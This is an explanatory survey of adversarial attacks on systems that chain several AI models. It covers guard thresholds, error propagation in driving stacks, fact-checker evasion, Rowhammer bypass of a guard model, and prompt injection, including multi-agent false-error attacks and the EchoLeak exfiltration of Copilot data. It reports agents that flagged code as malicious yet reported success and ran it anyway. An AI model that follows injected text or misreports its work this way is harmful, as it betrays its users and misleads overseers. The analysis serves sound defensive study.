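# Adversarial attacks on AI systems made of several models, and on the AI defences inside them

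## Adversarial inputs, composed systems and defences: the basic notions

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. It centres on adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make a model decide differently from what its designers intended. The field developed around single models, such as a spam filter or a program that names the animal in a photograph. Many products are now composed systems, which join several models and programs so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Some of these models serve only as defences that check the others, but an attacker can choose inputs for them too, so a defence can have the same weakness as the model it protects.

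### A score and a threshold

Most classifiers compute a number and compare it with a threshold. A simple example is the spam filter that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) first defeated and then repaired in *Adversarial Classification*. It was a naive Bayes filter, a standard design that treats each word of an email as separate evidence. The filter uses mail that has already been sorted to estimate how much more often a word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. It adds up the logarithms for the words in an email, plus one for the overall share of spam, to get the email's score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the email goes to the junk folder. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so someone who would hate to lose a legitimate email sets it high.

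When the score is a weighted sum, the classifier is linear, and a small example shows how it can fail. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Every pixel has a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and the classifier blocks any image that scores 4 or more. A harmful image in mid-range greys scores 7. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but a thousand of them lower it by 5, so the image now scores 2 and passes. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each shift at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.16.

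Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a shift of size ε on each input, the score moves by ε × m × n, so small shifts can add up to a large change when there are many inputs. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

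Some inputs are harder to push across the threshold. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, calculates the change required for a linear classifier by dividing the gap between score and threshold by the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the example, the gap is 3 and the length is about 3.2, so the change spread over 1,000 pixels is 0.03 per pixel. The image's true class must also stay the same, or the attacker has only turned a harmful image into a harmless one. Such a change always exists when the image is closer to the boundary the classifier has learned than to the true boundary between the two classes. If the two boundaries run in very different directions, it exists even when the image is closer to the true one.

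Researchers dispute how far this explains deep neural networks, which stack many non-linear steps. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption but found that the networks were more non-linear in the directions that attacks take than in random ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers do not always suffer from the problem. It also reviews several rival explanations, including that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but can be destroyed by a small change. The phenomenon itself is not in doubt, and theorists are still studying it, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The arithmetic is best taken as proof that many small changes can add up to a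 flipped decision, not as a full theory of why modern models fail.

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few wording changes could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) identifies a forerunner in 1988. The name "adversarial examples" came in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which studied image classifiers. NIST credits the same discovery, also in 2013, to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, online version 2017), whose attacks got malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

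Two findings from 2013 still matter for defences. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of digit classifiers to zero with changes of about 0.06 on the brightness scale. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the classifier's answers were still correct. Designers who test a model with random noise therefore learn very little about what a deliberate attacker can do. The researchers also found that inputs built to fool one model fooled others, including some trained on different data. This transfer was uneven, with error rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair of models.

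### An email assistant with two guards

An assistant that handles email for office staff might work as follows. An employee types a request, and an input guard, a model that allows or blocks requests, scores it. If the request passes, a planning model (a large language model) works out what to do. It can use document retrieval, a search program that adds passages from the mailbox and shared files to the planning model's input, beside the employee's request. The planning model can also trigger tools, which are ordinary programs that send a message, add a calendar entry or open an attachment. A language model that acts through tools over several steps is an agent. The planning model then writes an answer, which an output guard scores before the employee sees it. Slides by Vassilev, hosted by NIST, show a similar layout for company chatbots, with a language model connected to documents, databases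 and the web on one side and to programs that generate email on the other.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find last week's invoices and forward the unpaid ones to the accounts department. The input guard scores only the employee's request, a single harmless sentence. The planning model then reads the invoices, which outsiders wrote, and the email tool forwards some of them. The output guard scores only a line reporting that three invoices have gone to accounts, after the emails have been sent.

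McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, express a system with two guards as a formula. Let q be the request and m(q) the answer that the unguarded model would give. Let f and g be the scores of the input guard and the output guard, each between 0 and 1, and let t₁ and t₂ be their thresholds. Then:

answer(q) = m(q), if f(q) < t₁ and g(m(q)) < t₂; otherwise a refusal.

A request that scores 0.2 against an input threshold of 0.5 reaches the model. If the answer then scores 0.7 against an output threshold of 0.6, the employee still gets a refusal. An attacker who wants forbidden help therefore needs a single q that keeps f(q) below the input threshold, draws a harmful answer from the model, and keeps that answer's score below the output threshold. The attacker writes only q, and can influence the output guard only through the model's answer. McKenzie and colleagues judge the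 answer against what the attacker originally wanted to know, so a harmless answer to a watered-down request counts as a failed attack.

The formula covers the input and output text. Retrieval and tools are inside m, where neither guard scores anything unless the designers add further checks.

### Misses and false alarms

A guard errs when it lets a harmful item through (a miss, or false negative) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). The table gives invented scores for eight requests to the email assistant, with the input guard's decision on each at three thresholds.

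| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move Tuesday's meeting | harmless | 0.05 | allow | allow | allow |
| Add up last week's invoices | harmless | 0.15 | allow | allow | allow |
| Explain why an email looks like a scam | harmless | 0.35 | **block** | allow | allow |
| Forward a report on a virus to the IT desk | harmless | 0.55 | **block** | **block** | allow |
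| Write a false payment reminder in routine office language | harmful | 0.30 | block | **allow** | **allow** |
| Write to a customer in the name of their bank | harmful | 0.60 | block | block | **allow** |
| Send a colleague's passwords to an outside address | harmful | 0.80 | block | block | block |
| Write a program that locks files for ransom | harmful | 0.95 | block | block | block |
| **Misses / false alarms** | | | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

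No threshold classifies all eight requests correctly, because the harmful payment reminder scores lower than two of the harmless requests. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the designers need a guard whose scores better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Dalvi and colleagues measured the trade-off between missed spam and false alarms on a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. They weighted the loss of a legitimate email 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as heavily as letting a spam message through. Misses rose from 94 to 124 to 165, while false alarms fell from two to one and stayed there. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481 at all three settings. A trade-off curve measured on ordinary mail holds only if nobody is tailoring messages to get past the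 filter.

Their repaired filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, brought the misses back to 93, 123 and 164, with no false alarms. But this result depended on the generous assumptions that the filter's designers knew the spammer's costs and methods, and that the spammer kept attacking the old filter.

False alarms also limit how strict a guard can be in practice. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are harmful, a guard with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about 100 harmless requests, ten times the number of harmful ones. A comparison of two guards means little unless both have the same false-alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their experiments until every system refused 15% of a set of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. Any successful attack on these systems is therefore stronger evidence than one on systems with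 a more practical false-alarm rate.

### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

Attacks on language models differ in who supplies the hostile text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The employee words a request so that the assistant does something its developer forbids, such as writing the ransom program. In a prompt injection, a third party supplies the text, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user or the developer. For example, someone might send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to the planning model. In that case the employee is the victim and has asked for nothing improper.

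The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking owes much to Simon Willison, who named prompt injection. Willison (2024) complains in a blog post that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking. The web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints his definition, under which prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its developer. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form ends up as part of a database command. Usage still varies. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, uses "direct prompt injection" for hostile input that the adversary enters directly, which includes much of what others call jailbreaking, and "indirect" for text that arrives through a third party. The difference matters to a designer because an input guard that scores only the employee's request may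 catch a jailbreak but cannot catch an instruction inside an invoice.

Attackers also differ in what they can observe. With white-box access, they know the model's weights and internal values, and can calculate which change to the input moves the score fastest. With black-box access, they see only what the system returns. Many real cases fall between the two. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical for attackers, and the white-box setting chiefly as a way to test a system against the worst case. White-box tests may also include adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence they are trying to beat.

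Keeping a model secret gives its defenders only limited protection. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected early on that it was unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter perfectly. They then showed how an attacker can learn enough about a linear filter to construct attacks on it. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically succeed against modern classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it with full access, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Biggio and Roli point out that attackers always know something about the target. Anyone who sends mail to the office can guess that an email assistant reads messages and can send them, which narrows down what is worth trying.

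### Three ways for a defence to fail

Biggio and Roli sort attacks by the kind of damage they do, and NIST uses the same three categories: violations of integrity, privacy and availability. In the email assistant, someone violates integrity by evading a guard, so that a harmful request or answer scores below the threshold. The staff may not notice, because the assistant keeps working normally for everyone else.

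Privacy fails when the defence leaks information. An outsider who sends the assistant many messages and sees which ones it refuses may learn a guard's threshold, or something about its training examples, even if nothing harmful gets through.

Availability fails when an attacker makes the defence act wrongly against the people it serves. A competitor might send invoices to the office with phrases chosen to push a guard's score over the threshold, so that the assistant refuses to handle them and the bills go unpaid. Lowering the threshold to stop evasion makes this sabotage easier, because milder text is then enough to trigger a refusal.

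## How one model's error passes through a chain of models

An attacker who fools one model in a composed system has only changed an intermediate result. The attack matters if the error propagates, meaning it passes through the remaining components and changes the final decision. Later components may absorb the error, leaving the decision correct, or amplify it, so that a brief or slight error has a large or lasting effect. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, where a detector, a tracker, a planner and the brakes form a long chain, and it is easy to observe whether the car stopped.

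### A bound that predicts little

Suppose a chain has three components, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. For an input x, the final output is:

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

A component's sensitivity (mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant) is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. Call the sensitivities L₁, L₂ and L₃. If someone changes the input by an amount d, the first component's output changes by at most L₁ × d, the second's by at most L₂ × L₁ × d, and so on. The final output therefore changes by at most:

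L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × d

If three models in a chain have sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 3, an input change of 0.01 moves the final output by at most 0.03. If that output is a guard's score of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, no input change of that size can flip the decision. But if each sensitivity is 20, the bound for the same input change is 80, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

The bound is often far too high because it assumes that every component amplifies the same change by its maximum factor. Suppose one component multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each has a sensitivity of 10, so the bound allows a change to grow a hundredfold, but the two components together leave both numbers unchanged.

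The bound becomes infinite when a component makes a hard decision. For example, a guard with a threshold of 0.5 gives opposite answers at 0.499 and 0.501, so its sensitivity has no finite value. The formula also treats each input separately, whereas many real components retain information from earlier inputs, and that information largely determines whether an error dies out or grows.

### Five missed frames, or one bad one

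Suppose an attack hides an object from a car's detector in 60% of video frames, independently in each frame, and the car stops tracking the object only after five missed frames in a row. The chance that the detector misses the object in all five frames of a given window is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so most of the detector's errors don't make the car lose track of the object.

But the attacker has more than one chance to cause five misses in a row. In 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video, the chance of at least one such run is about 64%. Real misses also tend to cluster, because the angle and the light hardly change between frames, which makes long runs more likely.

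A tracker can amplify a detection error from a single frame. For example, a simple tracker might follow a stationary object inside a box 40 pixels wide. It links a new box to the track if the box overlaps the predicted position, and it takes the object's velocity from the last movement. In one frame, an attack shifts the box 30 pixels to the right. The shifted box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker accepts it, stores a velocity of 30 pixels per frame and predicts a position 60 pixels from the start. The detector then works correctly again, but the true box no longer overlaps the prediction, so the tracker follows an object that isn't there. If the shift had been 15 pixels, the true box would still have overlapped the prediction, and the next correct frame would have pulled the track back towards the object.

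In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) exploited this weakness to attack a common tracker design. In this design, a Kalman filter estimates each object's position and velocity by blending each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. The tracker started a track after six frames of consistent detections and deleted it after 60 frames without any, as earlier work recommended for 30 frames per second.

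An attacker who only hides an object must therefore succeed for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at more than 98% per frame, which no attack had reached. Even that is too low if each frame's outcome is independent, since an attack that works in 59 of every 60 frames on average would succeed in all 60 frames of a given window only 36% of the time.

Their own attack shifted the box instead. The false track could then last for two seconds. The detector found the real object again at once, but the object had no track for a fifth of a second. The attack could make a parked car seem to cut in front of the vehicle, or a car ahead seem to leave the lane. On 20 dashcam clips, hand-picked from a random sample of 100, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded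 at most 25% of the time. With a single frame, it succeeded in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on a setting of the filter.

These were digital changes to recorded video. An attack succeeded if the real object no longer matched any existing track, so the experiment did not test whether a car would brake or crash. *ControlLoc* (2024) reports that the digital attack had limited effect. It presents a printed patch that worked four times as well, with an average success rate of 77.5% in physical tests that included real vehicles.

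### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how earlier attacks on stop-sign detectors affected a simulated car. They printed the attacked signs at full size and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance, then made a driving simulator drop detections at random to match those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers. It made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

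The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, averaged over distance, but none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign. The attacks worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

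The 71.2% average also overstates the attack's effect, because it counts every distance beyond 20 metres as a success. The detector, an older model called YOLOv2, never found even an untouched sign at those distances. Based on the detection rates Wang and colleagues list, an untouched sign would have scored 66% on the same measure.

They then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car can stop in time. The table gives results for the original and redesigned versions of two attacks, RP₂ and FTE, on three detectors.

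| Attack and detector | Success over all distances | Success at the decisive distances | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

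The 10% needed a further adjustment to the pattern. A gain of about 20 points against the detector took the car from never running the sign to running it in roughly 70% of trials. The average over all distances, taken alone, would have been misleading for both versions.

The finding that the original attacks were harmless depended on how the rest of the car was set up. With gentler braking and trackers configured as in real driving software, one of the original attacks made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. It never did so with hard braking. A different attack, a printed T-shirt that hid pedestrians, led to collisions in about 47% of runs even before the redesign. The attackers had white-box access to the detectors throughout. The simulator also dropped detections at random, whereas real misses cluster, so real cars might tolerate fewer errors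 than the simulated one.

### Memory in commercial cars, and later simulations

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. They built the attack patterns using public sign-recognition models and relied on the patterns also working on the cars' systems. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%.

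One likely cause is that many of these cars, once they detect a sign, remember it until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. If there are five such moments, each with an independent 60% chance of success, hiding a sign works about 8% of the time and faking one about 99%. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to include this memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

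Simulations also suggest that an error must last to affect what the system does. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a flower image with a hidden stop-sign pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA driving simulator. One pedestrian raised the number of stop signs that the driving model reported but never made the car stop. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of the image, did not stop it either. When the two walked along with the car, staying in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

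The plain flower, without the hidden pattern, stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and ordinary shirts did so in one. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the pattern and three without it could easily be chance, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of persistence than for that of the adversarial pattern. The researchers had also checked 27 driving programs and found only one that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on without them. The others might have seemed to resist this attack simply because they handle real stop signs badly.

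In driving, errors can also grow because the car's movement changes what its camera records next. Closed-loop tests include this feedback. *AD²* (2026) warns that errors can cascade through the loop and that researchers have rarely studied the loop under attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a simulation study, cites earlier work in which small perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures.

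Newer driving models that reason in language before they steer do not reliably withstand attacks. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that, in closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72.0% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48.0% against its successor. When a drive would have ended in the wrong lane or off the road anyway, the attack tended to make the failure happen sooner. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign simulation as a reason to run closed-loop tests on physical hardware.

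### What happens before the first model

Most systems alter an input before any model receives it. They resize or compress images, and some rephrase text. Like other components of the chain, this preprocessing can weaken an attack or help it succeed.

In the previous section's example, the attacker shifted some pixels of a thousand-pixel image up by 0.05 and others down. If a program first averages neighbouring pixels, many of the opposite shifts cancel. Compression that discards fine detail can have a similar effect. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can shift all the pixels in each group of neighbours in the same direction, which weakens the attack somewhat, or can use coarser patterns that survive compression.

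Resizing can also help the attacker. A crude program might shrink an image to a tenth of its width and height by keeping every tenth pixel in each direction, so the model receives only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who alters that 1% controls the model's entire input, while a person looking at the full image may notice very little.

### Rewriting claims to mislead a fact-checker

Text pipelines fail in ways that resemble the driving cases, but researchers have studied them much less. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four systems that check political claims. Each system searches for evidence on a claim, compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict. A poor search can therefore lead to a wrong verdict even when the comparison model is working well.

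The attack used one language model to reword each claim while keeping its meaning, and a second model to revise the strategy after each failure. The test covered 500 real claims, with up to ten attempts on each. The only feedback was whether the verdict was true or false, which didn't show which stage had stopped the attack. An attempt succeeded if the reworded claim passed automatic checks for meaning and fluency and received a wrong verdict.

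| System | How it finds evidence | Accuracy on original claims | Attack success | Attack success after text simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | live web search | 86.2% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | Google search | 71.2% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | Google search | 82.4% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster (older system) | word matching | 61.0% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

The success rates seem to count only claims that the system had judged correctly before the attack: 86 of 431 would give Perplexity's 19.95%.

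Older attacks that swap words or characters reached at most 3.90% on the three modern systems. The comparison is uneven because those attacks need a model's probabilities, so they had to be run on a substitute model, and the results might not transfer to the real systems. Bethany and colleagues point out that their rewriter still achieved 14.55% to 35.92% without the second model. But that version also queried the real systems directly, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rewriting whole sentences from the benefit of direct access.

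The 97% for ClaimBuster also needs care, because the system often answered that it had too little information and the researchers counted that as an error. In a workplace that passes undecided claims to a person, that answer would stop the error from going further. Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool, which doesn't fit the link the researchers draw between higher accuracy and resistance. Four systems are too few to show which part of the design matters.

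A more serious doubt is whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Successful ones were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read and full of words such as "might" and "reportedly". Adding "reportedly" to a false statement may make it true. A language model from the same family as the rewriter checked for such changes, along with two measures of similarity, but nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may have been right. The results also come from a single run.

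Simplifying the text before it entered the pipeline cut the attack's success by 40% to 65%, which suggests that preprocessing can remove much of what the rewriter adds. But the researchers report no attack designed to survive the simplifier, and give no figures for how it affects verdicts on ordinary claims. A simplifier built from a language model also reads hostile text, which gives attackers another place to attempt a prompt injection.

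### Faults underneath the models

All of these attacks change an input and leave the chain itself intact. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) argue that considering only such attacks misses a large part of the danger. Composed systems run on ordinary software and shared hardware, and a fault in either can remove the component that would have stopped an attack.

One example is a system with a paraphrasing step, a guard model and a language model that writes the answer. A jailbreak that relies on exact wording would normally fail because the paraphraser changes the wording. But designers often let requests skip the paraphraser when it is out of service, since it improves quality but is not essential. An attacker who can crash it through a software flaw can therefore get the jailbreak past this step with its wording intact.

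The guard fails because it holds its own copy of the request. The attacker runs a program on the same physical machine and uses Rowhammer, which accesses memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring cells. A flipped bit can cause the guard to process and approve a harmless-looking version of the request while the language model receives the original.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that the whole attack succeeds 57% to 77% of the time, but they did not measure this end to end. For one variant, they multiplied a 97.3% chance of flipping the bit, taken from earlier work on memory, by an 82% chance of evading the guard and an 82% chance of a successful jailbreak, which gives 65%. Both 82% figures come from tests on 50 harmful requests. The calculation assumes the steps succeed independently, and it leaves out the chance of crashing the paraphraser and of landing on the right machine.

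The calculation is therefore weak evidence about how often such an attack would work, but the attack exploits a real design flaw. If a safety step is optional, an attacker who can switch it off removes its protection. Designers can make the system refuse requests while the paraphraser is down, but then anyone who can crash the paraphraser can stop the whole service.

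## Outside text that a system takes as instructions

A prompt injection can succeed without any model misreading its input, unlike an attack that hides a stop sign from a car, which works because the detector makes a mistake about what is on the road. The planning model may understand every sentence of a hostile email, and the tools may run exactly as designed, yet the system does what the sender wanted instead of what its user did.

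### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the email assistant, this sequence contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and any documents the search found. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to prioritise their own instructions and the user's request. This training makes the model less likely to follow a command in a document, but no rule in the software prevents it from doing so. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, prompt injection persists because models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from data.

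A program can reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, by sending the database its command and the text from a form separately. The database then never runs the text as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language is too flexible for the strict checks that work on structured input.

People often want an assistant to act on requests in the documents it reads, so designers cannot simply make the model ignore them all. For example, a supplier may request payment by a certain date in an invoice, and a colleague may ask for a file by noon in an email. Whether the assistant should comply depends on who wrote the text and what the user wants done with it.

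### From the inbox to the email tool

Suppose an outsider sends the office an invoice containing a passage that asks the assistant for copies of last month's customer emails. A few days later, an employee asks the assistant to forward last week's unpaid invoices to accounts, as in the earlier example.

The search program ranks documents by their relevance to the request and has no information about whether their authors can be trusted, so it retrieves the hostile invoice. The planning model reads the invoice alongside the employee's request and draws up a list of steps. If the injection works, the list includes sending the customer emails to the outsider as well as forwarding the invoices. The email tool then receives a valid command from the planning model and sends the emails, because the employee has the right to send them. Neither guard intervenes, because neither scores the invoice or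 the outgoing emails.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains the danger with almost the same example. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. An attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every assistant that summarises them, without choosing a particular victim.

A planning model that follows instructions in outside text has arguably misclassified data as a command, and developers do train models to avoid this. But the wording alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is legitimate. A request to send last month's customer emails to a certain address is proper if it comes from an employee but attempted theft if it comes from an outsider. A guard that scores only the text must give both requests the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Some designs therefore label text by origin and restrict what it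 can trigger, instead of relying on a detector to recognise hostile wording.

Computer security has an older name for a program in this position, the confused deputy. The program has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets the program to use that authority on their behalf. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper and suggest that designers of systems with several agents either don't know about the idea or ignore it.

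In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of attacks through outside text. Earlier work had mostly concerned people who typed hostile input into a model themselves. According to Reddy and Gujral, Greshake's team showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its developer's rules. An attacker could therefore plant text in something the chatbot would read, without having access to the chatbot itself. Triedman and colleagues recount that by 2024 other researchers were using the method to hijack agents built on a wide variety of models. By then the models could also use tools, so a successful injection could do more than change what a chatbot wrote.

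### When agents trust each other's reports

In a multi-agent system, one agent might browse the web and another write code, while an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. The web agent reads text from strangers, but the orchestrator receives that text as a report from another part of its own system. If the report doesn't mark which text came from outside, the orchestrator can treat a hostile request as a trusted agent's finding.

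Triedman and colleagues tested this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. Their attack imitated the messages that agents use to coordinate, such as error reports. In the main experiment, the user asked the system to look at a web page that contained a false error message. To recover from the error, the system downloaded a file and tried to run it. The file contained a short program that would have given an attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers had altered the agent that runs code to record the attempt and stop.

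They ran the attack 60 times for each combination of system and model, using three versions of the error and two wordings of the user's request. For comparison, they tried three injection texts from earlier research and had the user ask for the hostile program directly. The table gives the share of trials in which the system would have run the hostile program.

| System | Attack through false errors (lowest to highest, by model) | Earlier injection texts | Direct request from the user |
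|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task list | 33% to 88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without one | 38% to 98% | no figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 60% to 100% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 43% to 62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 2% to 90% | 0% | 50% |

Triedman and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the system. Those averages don't match their results for individual models, which give about 49% to 77%, but both ranges are far above the results for the earlier injection texts.

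A model's own refusals gave little protection. When the user asked directly for the hostile program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. When the attack came through the web page, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of trials. The model had learned to refuse recognisable requests for harm, but the attack looked like a fault the system had to work around.

A system could still run malicious code after one of its agents had flagged it or refused to write it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent commented in the code that it was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

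The near-zero results for the earlier injection texts don't show that these systems resist prompt injection. The researchers took those texts from work on single agents, but tailored their own attack to the way the agents coordinate. Their attack, which they present as a new category, still consists of a third party's text that a system follows as if it had authority. The frameworks ran close to their default settings, without added defences, and the models are now two years old.

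An injection can also copy itself from one agent to another. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari in which hostile text spread through a system because it contained an instruction for each agent to repeat it in its output. With GPT-4o, the agents took harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues later spread such text between assistants in a simulated company email system, though how well this worked depended on the model and on how each assistant retrieved old messages.

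Newer models can be much better at ignoring instructions in messages meant for other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board. Posts on the board encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, followed these instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra used the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

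### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files that its user can read. The researchers reported the flaw privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The company reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

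Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the case from Aim Labs' report. The attacker needed no account in the organisation and only had to send an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material. The email's hidden instructions made Copilot include some of that material in a web address within its answer. If any program then requested that address, the data would reach the attacker's server.

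Microsoft had several defences that might have stopped this. A classifier trained to detect prompt injections missed the email because the text read like a normal business request to the human recipient. A second defence removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing links, so the address stayed in the answer.

The employee would still have had to click on something. The attack avoided this by presenting the address as that of an image, which the program displaying the answer fetched automatically. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The program contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and sent the data with the request. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken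 image, and the answer didn't mention the email.

Each defence checked for something narrower than the leak Microsoft needed to prevent. The classifier checked whether the email looked like an attack, the link filter checked for known link notations, and the last rule checked only the first site contacted. None checked whether confidential text was leaving the organisation because an outsider had asked for it. The retrieval program, the image display and the Teams service all worked normally.

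Researchers showed that EchoLeak, a prompt injection sent by email, could take data from a real product, Copilot, but no one is known to have lost data to it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data from an AI product in service, which slightly overstates the evidence. The attack is usually called "zero-click", but an employee had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

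### Injection rates for current models

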